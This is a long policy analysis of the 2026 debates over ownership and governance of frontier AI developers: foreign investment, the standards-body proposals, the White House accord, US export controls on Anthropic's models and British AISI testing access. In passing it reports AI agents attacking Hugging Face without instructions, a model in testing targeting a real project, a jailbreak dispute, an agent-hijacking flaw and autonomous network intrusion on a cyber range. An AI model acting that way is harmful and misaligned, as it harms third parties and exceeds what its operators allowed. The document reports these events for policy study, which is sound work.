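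Even a large investment may not bring a vote. Amazon and Alphabet were due to own about 28 percent of Anthropic together after the listing, but strategic partners mostly hold class N shares, which carry no general vote. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of class N shares at the same time, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. Some of these investors also supply Anthropic's chips and computing power, which may give them more influence than their shares do.

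GIC also has a connection of this kind, through a partnership it formed with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management in August 2026 to build data centres. If any of the data centres were in Singapore, they could give its government more leverage than a 1 percent stake would.

MGX also invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024. Bostrom points out that investors can buy shares in all the plausible winners in case one becomes a monopoly. This suits a fund that wants profits better than a government that wants influence, because it spreads the same money over several smaller stakes.

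### The proposal for an American government stake

In June 2026, American officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government receiving some of their shares. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the companies would have given up the shares voluntarily and that the returns might have paid for a dividend to American households. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

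On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that other leading American developers give it stakes of the same size.

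The plan was still at an early stage in July, and none of the other companies had said whether it would take part. A public fund to hold the shares would probably need an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

The government's stakes in other companies show how much its control depends on the terms. It took nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but no seats on the board. In U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which gives it no part of the company's value but lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A golden share in a developer could give the government far more control than 5 percent of the ordinary shares.

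As a regulator, the government already has more power over developers than a 5 percent stake would bring. In June 2026, for example, an export control directive led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models. Ownership would give the government a financial interest in the companies' success, and Thubron reports that critics worry about it regulating companies from which it profits. Equal stakes in every large developer would remove the government's reason to favour one of them, but it could still be lenient with the whole industry.

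A government's own shares might give foreign shareholders a little protection, since the government would lose money by damaging the company. But if it seized the whole company, it would gain much more than it lost on a 5 percent stake.

### Criticisms and Bostrom's replies

Under Bostrom's model, the developer's leaders and the home state would control the project, and investors would be among those who share in the benefits, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong. The summary describes today's developers as already controlled by their own leaders. On that view, the model would mainly increase the home state's power.

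Bostrom considers it an advantage that both the company and the government would have significant power. A government that ran its own AGI project could take a dangerous step alone. Under open global investment, the company could refuse to take that step and the government could forbid it. This works as a check as long as the two sometimes disagree. But other countries would have no veto, and the close cooperation Bostrom recommends when AI is advancing quickly could make disagreement less likely.

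Some critics doubt that governments would respect investors' rights. China limits foreign investment and has significant control over its companies, and the United States may also be unable to make a credible promise to investors. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely his model is to come about, not whether it would be desirable. This defence is weak because the proposal's main attraction is that it is practical. He also argues that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States to keep its financial commitments. This is better evidence, but it only shows that investors expect to be paid, since they don't buy government bonds to gain a say in policy.

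Others object that the model changes little and does not specifically address misuse or an AI that escapes human control. Bostrom answers that governments could add rules for most of these problems, and that he intends the model only for the period before superintelligence. He agrees that people who want to pause AI development need a different plan.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom thinks moral criticism is a better response than punishing people financially for acting on the incentives that existed at the time. He would accept higher taxes, as long as they did not approach 100 percent. These would spread the profits more widely, although most of the revenue would go to the home state. They would do little to change who controls the developer, because a share like Anthropic's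 class F has no financial value to tax.

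## The developers' proposals of 2026: a standards body and a US-led forum

A foreign government that owns shares in a developer has a claim on its profits but hardly any say over its models. In 2026 the largest developers proposed rules and testing instead. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) counted three plans in five weeks, from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three leaders wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single American-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have, and said much less about other governments.

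### OpenAI's forum and the lunch at Évian

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met China's President Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body that included China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he said it could resemble the IAEA. One way to start would be to link the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes.

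Other governments would have quite different roles under these two ideas. Every member of the IAEA has a vote in its general conference, although a smaller board handles much of the important business. Only countries with an institute could join a network of institutes. Lehane also wanted American government researchers to test the most advanced models in a classified setting, and foreign partners would probably not see the results.

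The idea reached the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, at their summit in Évian, France, where they had lunch on 17 June with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The week before, the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that those at the lunch discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models.

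Lehane said afterwards that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea, and that he hoped common standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. Much of this account comes from OpenAI, so it may overstate how far the governments agreed. Lehane also described the forum as a place for democratic countries, although a month earlier he had wanted China in it.

The OpenAI side also reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian Prime Minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its decisions have no legal force. If governments copied this structure for AI, the developers would not be members.

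Altman set out his own proposal, a US-led international forum, in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main passages. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would agree on standards, publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

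Foreign governments would therefore have a place in Altman's forum, but it is unclear who would choose the other members, who would pay for it, or how it would settle disagreements. Tying access to obedience could also weaken the foreign members. A government whose hospitals and banks depended on American models might lose them if it opposed the United States over a rule. In Stone's terms, the United States would have structural power over nearly every other member.

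OpenAI expects this international system to grow out of American law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard that would prepare the way for a US-led global framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's national plan specified preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the tests, risk thresholds or organisations that would assess models. An international forum could not enforce standards that depended on those incomplete parts.

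### Hassabis's standards body and the FINRA model

On 14 July Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under government supervision. It is a private non-profit that charges its members fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, resolves disputes and monitors trading daily for manipulation.

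FINRA's power comes from American law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The industry pays for FINRA and supplies much of its expertise, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA must file changes to its rules with the SEC, which can reject them and can also amend existing rules on its own initiative. A broker whom FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

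In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. TechCentral, a South African news site, describes a board with an independent majority and some members from industry and the US government. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the members. If the developers chose the independent members, the majority would offer much less protection than it seems to.

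Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis argues that the body needs a large budget to hire excellent staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

The body's authority would grow in stages:

- **At first:** developers voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and looks for signs of deception.
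- **Once the tests work well:** a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
- **In a serious situation:** the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

The body would also decide which models count as frontier models by setting threshold scores on a group of benchmarks that it regularly updates. Developers below the threshold would be exempt, so the choice of benchmarks would determine whom the rules covered. The voluntary stage is weak because "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would technically comply.

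A slowdown would be the most important decision such a body could make, but Hassabis does not say whether the board could order one or would need the developers' consent. FINRA offers little guidance because it polices brokers' conduct and has never had to hold back a whole industry's products.

Hassabis's proposal gives foreign governments no seat and no right to be consulted, although its rules could apply to frontier models from any country. He hopes the American system will lead to shared international standards. According to TechCentral, he briefed European officials as well as the Trump administration before publishing. This made the Europeans informal partners at most, since the plan would not require anyone to consult them again.

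The proposal was popular in the industry. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive and several others, while Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it thoughtful. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

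### Amodei's agency and coalition

Amodei wanted the government to have, from the beginning, the power to block a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before they carry passengers. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model or reverse its release.

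The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. Amodei does not describe a board or say who would pay. The President appoints the head of the FAA with the Senate's approval, so an AI agency set up the same way would answer only to the home state. Amodei sees some danger in this and wants the law to limit the blocking power to the four risks and to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

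Amodei would include other governments through a separate coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also align their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, and defend each other against hostile uses of it. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei wants membership to be attractive and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear.

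Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This would protect a small country from having to accept rules it had voted against, but it would protect the United States much more, because the most important models would fall under American authority. Canada could decide what Canadian companies did with a model, but it would have no vote on whether the American agency blocked the model or Washington stopped its export. Members that produce chips or chipmaking equipment would have some leverage, because they could withhold those products.

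In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
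2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. As with Hassabis's slowdown, a few companies and their home states would decide whether to take this second step, and the effects would be worldwide. The evaluators would have better information than most foreign governments, but they would only verify and report, and could not stop a release.

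The following table compares the plans.

| Plan | Who would take part | Who would pay | What it could decide | Position of foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Governments, technical experts and others | Unclear | Standards, and access for those who follow them | A place in the forum, with no known voting rule |
| Hassabis's standards body | Technical experts and open-source representatives, perhaps also industry and the US government | Mostly industry | Tests, later entry to the US market, possibly a slowdown | None |
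| Amodei's federal agency | The US government and the testers it authorises | Not stated | Whether to block or withdraw a model | None |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies, later perhaps others | Not stated | Coordination between states that keep their own authority | Membership without a vote on American models |

### The Standards Authority and the White House accord

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Stan's publication had not confirmed the report.

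The companies had first wanted federal oversight, which a draft executive order would have provided, but the draft did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They still modeled the Authority on FINRA, although without federal oversight the Authority would lack FINRA's most important feature. No agency would approve its rules or hear appeals, and no law would compel developers to join. The report did not describe any enforcement powers.

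On 29 September Trump and six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The "Joint Commitment" that people discussed in October was this same document.

Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. It would also hire an independent auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which overlaps with the proposed Authority's job.

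The accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It did not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and the published commitments do not appear to give the US government a right to see their findings. No foreign government signed. A partner such as AISI could be a useful outside evaluator, but the company would have to choose it.

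The text allows for stronger rules later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the document opens a path to self-regulation and is mostly a positive step, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

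Amodei had signed the accord, but in November he still asked for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had by then started working with embedded evaluators. The accord's signatories have promised an auditor, but an auditor who visits occasionally may miss things that an evaluator with daily access would notice.

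### China's place

China has its own frontier developers, so a body that leaves it out can set standards for only part of the industry. Of the developers' plans, only Lehane's proposal in May offered China membership from the start. White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and it was unclear whether they would accept common guidelines with China.

Hassabis would apply his tests to Chinese models but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit them. Access to the American market would give the body some leverage over companies that want to sell there. It would have much less over a developer that publishes its weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access and released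 his latest model openly.

Amodei wants democracies to restrict China's supply of chips and chip-making equipment, but he also wants to coordinate with it on safety, and these aims are hard to combine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To China, this looks like a request to stay behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance.

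Export controls and cooperation have coexisted before. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA while building up their nuclear arsenals, which is the precedent Altman cites. But both already had the bomb, and the agency mainly inspected other countries, whereas an agreement to slow down AI would restrict its strongest members.

In September, when Trump hosted Xi on a state visit, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about AI. The American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They planned another exchange by November. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline in his November essay. Neither the developers nor America's allies have a formal part in this cooperation. The hotline could help both sides contain an accident, but it does not commit either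 to a standard or a slower pace.

China also has alternatives to an American body. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings (2026) reports that China wants to build its own institutions for AI governance. A United Nations forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July. The more countries join these alternatives, the weaker a US-led forum's claim to set world standards, even if it includes most of the leading developers.

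### Whether developers should write the rules

The developers would help design nearly all of these systems and would pay for at least one of them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Shared limits on speed can make a leader's position more secure, whatever its motives.

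In a related criticism reported by TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to companies would solve the companies' problems and let governments look busy. Without real consequences for those who ignore it, he says, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". In his view, international bodies that set standards for banks and against money laundering worked because countries and firms that ignored them faced such consequences.

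Hassabis has partial answers to these criticisms. The developers know most about their own models, so the body would consult them on the first tests. Over time it would gain enough expertise to write its own tests, which it would keep secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The tests would eventually be compulsory. But the companies would still supply most of the budget, and he does not say what would happen if they threatened to cut it.

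Amodei's plan deals with this better, because a government could block a model even if every developer objected. But it also gives the government more opportunities for abuse, such as delaying a company it dislikes, so Amodei asks for legal protections. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the three leaders disagree mainly about whether the government alone should be the final referee.

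The voluntary accord agreed in September is the weakest answer to Wheeler. It could begin at once, and a company that broke its public promise to the President might suffer for it. But the companies choose their own auditors and write the standards together, so an outsider who thought the standards too weak would have nobody to appeal to.

### Countries without a seat

TechCentral argues that nothing in Hassabis's framework would give South Africa, or any other African government, a say in which models reach its market. An American test would affect these countries anyway. If a model failed, the developer might withdraw it everywhere. If it passed, the test would still reflect the risks that worried Americans. For example, a model might be safe in English but easy to misuse in Zulu, and a board without African members would have less reason to check.

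The best reply is that published tests would be more predictable than the sudden export order of June. Clear rules can help countries that have no vote, as Intelsat's price rule did. But that rule was in a treaty, whereas Hassabis's body would revise its tests perhaps every three months. The American government would also keep its power over exports. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any developer that became inconvenient.

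A coalition of democracies would give more countries a place, but it would leave out some whose cooperation matters, most obviously China. It would also leave out Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy but whose state-backed fund has invested in several leading American developers. Amodei replies that the coalition would grow, and that its chips, models and security guarantees would persuade other states to meet its standards. This may work for countries that mainly want access, but it is less likely to work for a country that can build or buy an alternative, and the threat of exclusion gives such a country a reason to do so.

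Late members would also join on terms that others had written. Intelsat's interim agreement set a date for reopening its rules, but neither Hassabis nor Amodei proposes one.

### The case for starting at home

Some of Trump's allies object even to a national regulator. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicted that models would face long queues for approval and that this would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser until June, had also ruled out an AI version of the agency that approves medicines.

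Fortune answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks's worry about delay is reasonable, since developers release models often and a slow tester could hold all of them up. But the worry applies more to a badly staffed agency than to testing itself, and Hassabis's large budget for staff and computing power is meant to prevent such delays. The argument about China is also weaker if the two governments can agree on some common limits.

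Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a middle course that he calls private governance. The government would authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This gives companies a stronger reason to join than prestige does. Several certifiers could compete to find better methods, but because developers would choose among them, they might also compete to be lenient. The scheme therefore depends on the government being willing to withdraw a bad certifier's licence.

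Amodei's proposal overlaps with Ball's in letting the government authorise private testers. Both, like Hassabis's framework and Lehane's account of the state laws, start with American law and leave international arrangements for later. The practical case for this order is that the United States can bind its own developers without a treaty, and that a tested national system would give foreign partners something definite to join.

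The order matters to those partners because, by the time they were invited, the Americans would have chosen the tests, the thresholds and the auditors, and companies would have built their procedures around them. Foreign governments have the most influence while these choices are still open, but in 2026 they had only a lunch, some briefings and the prospect of a forum. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the White House accord a week later did not include them.

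## Foreign access to American models in 2026, withdrawn and restored

By the time of the White House accord, foreign governments had seen how quickly they could lose access to American models. In June 2026 an export order barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, the British testing institute. Washington reversed each decision within three weeks of its becoming public, but no foreign government had a right to compel the reversal.

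### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was already restricting its strongest model before the government stepped in. It launched Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not sell it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix such flaws (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). TNO, a Dutch research organisation, described the first participants as leading American technology firms. By June the programme included about 100 companies and institutions, according to The Indian Express.

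Outsiders benefited indirectly, because repaired software is safer for everyone who uses it. But a European bank outside the programme could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws.

In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for approved organisations, had fewer.

### The export order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats giving foreigners controlled technology as an export.

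Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to do this to ensure compliance. Presumably it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

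The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account, which is that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had not responded seriously. If the administration is right, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had far more influence over Anthropic's models through a security warning than through its shares.

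Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already public. The company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and private testers. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Britain therefore had unusually good information about the model, but it had no say in whether British users could keep using it.

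### What foreign users and governments could do

The order made no exception for allies, even those in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chain for chips and AI. Foreign users could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. These were probably good enough for many tasks, but Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

Foreign governments could also complain. The day after the order, a group of Australian researchers, technologists and other citizens published an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), asking their government to act. The European Commission warned that security measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Some European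 lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. G7 leaders could raise the matter with the developers at the Évian lunch, but the developers could not lift the order.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Many of these institutions were already in Project Glasswing. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, who were the first foreigners to regain access to the model. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

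Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A lawyer at a free speech organisation complained to Reuters that nobody knew how the government had chosen the companies. Altman's company was limiting its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and he said he disliked officials "picking the customers".

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

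- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the US government.

The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Complaints from allies may have hastened the decision, but Lutnick cited only Anthropic's cooperation and the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. Anthropic made all its commitments to the US government, although the order had affected users around the world.

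Lifting the controls did not restore foreign access to Mythos 5. According to Kumari, Anthropic first restored it to a limited group of approved American organisations and kept discussing wider access with the government. Some foreign public bodies did get it. AISI was testing the model in July, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released the model's successor.

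### How AISI came to test models

AISI's access depended on goodwill from the start. Britain founded the institute in November 2023, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to AISI's list of updates. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

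Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described the tests as voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot make a company hand over a model, and that only legislation could give it that power.

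The developers had reasons to cooperate anyway. AISI employed former OpenAI and Google staff, so a developer got an expert outside examination of its model. The developer could also tell customers and governments that an independent public body had tested the product.

### What the tests gave Britain

Early access gave the British government information it could not have got from the public product. Developers sometimes let AISI test a model with its safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who got round them. A government that waited for release would normally see only the protected version and might underestimate the danger.

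The tests also produced findings that developers could use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. In one comparison, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. This figure comes from *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, by DSIT, the government department responsible for AISI. The safeguards clearly got better, but developers had their own reasons to improve them, and the figure does not separate AISI's contribution from theirs.

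OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides more direct evidence that government tests changed products. The company says its work with the two institutes led to "real-world security improvements", including quick repairs of flaws and stronger safeguards. For example, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with an attack that took over the agent could have impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time.

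But CAISI is the American institute. AISI also worked with OpenAI on its safeguards, and at least one of its findings probably led to a repair. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a voluntary tester can improve a product, but not that one could stop a release, because OpenAI was free to ignore the findings.

The third benefit was Britain's standing abroad. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help, and several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Other governments wanted to learn from AISI's testing of Mythos Preview in April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain made agreements with Australia in May and Germany in June. Much of this interest came from AISI's knowledge of models that other governments could not examine, so losing access to American models would also have weakened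 Britain's position with its other partners.

### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to include international partners.

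Anthropic did not explain the decision. According to Minval Politika's summary, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it but had no confirmation. In August, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, according to Mint.

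On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who explained that the developers were American and that the government had done the same "with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished testing it.

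News reports differ on whether the companies had a choice. Politico and Bloomberg's first report, carried by Business Standard, both called it a request. A British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's article on the reversal, carried by NDTV Profit, instead describes a policy that "required" White House approval, but it names no law or order. The executive order that Trump had signed in June does not settle the question, because it created only a voluntary system in which developers offer a model to the US government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

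"Request" is therefore the better word, but refusing would have been risky, especially for Anthropic, because it had promised in June to cooperate on protocols for future models and Lutnick could reimpose the export controls. In Stone's terms this was informal power, and it worked without a formal order because the government had recently used its formal power.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, and the British government confirmed this the next day. Narayan, by then AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought ministers and technology executives together, had also helped.

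Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. AISI normally tests a model before its launch, and the reversal came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched.

Britain appears to have had real influence on the reversal. The American position was public, British ministers argued against it, and Washington dropped it. But the administration was also becoming more willing to accept safety measures in general. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. American agencies may also have finished the reviews they wanted, so it is hard to say how much of the change British lobbying caused.

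When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Access since October

He was right, at least about OpenAI. The company confirmed to the press that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of a testing incident, but it concerned Mythos 5, which AISI already had in July.

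The test of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates what Britain gets from early access. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. The model began with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the part used for research. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

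| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises several warnings that AISI attached to these results. The models had no safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's router made the task easier than AISI had intended. The network was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's.

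Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the results seriously. It said that the newest models might already be able to break into some British company networks on their own, and told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expected openly available models to develop similar abilities during 2027. The Prime Minister saw the findings before AISI published them on 1 December.

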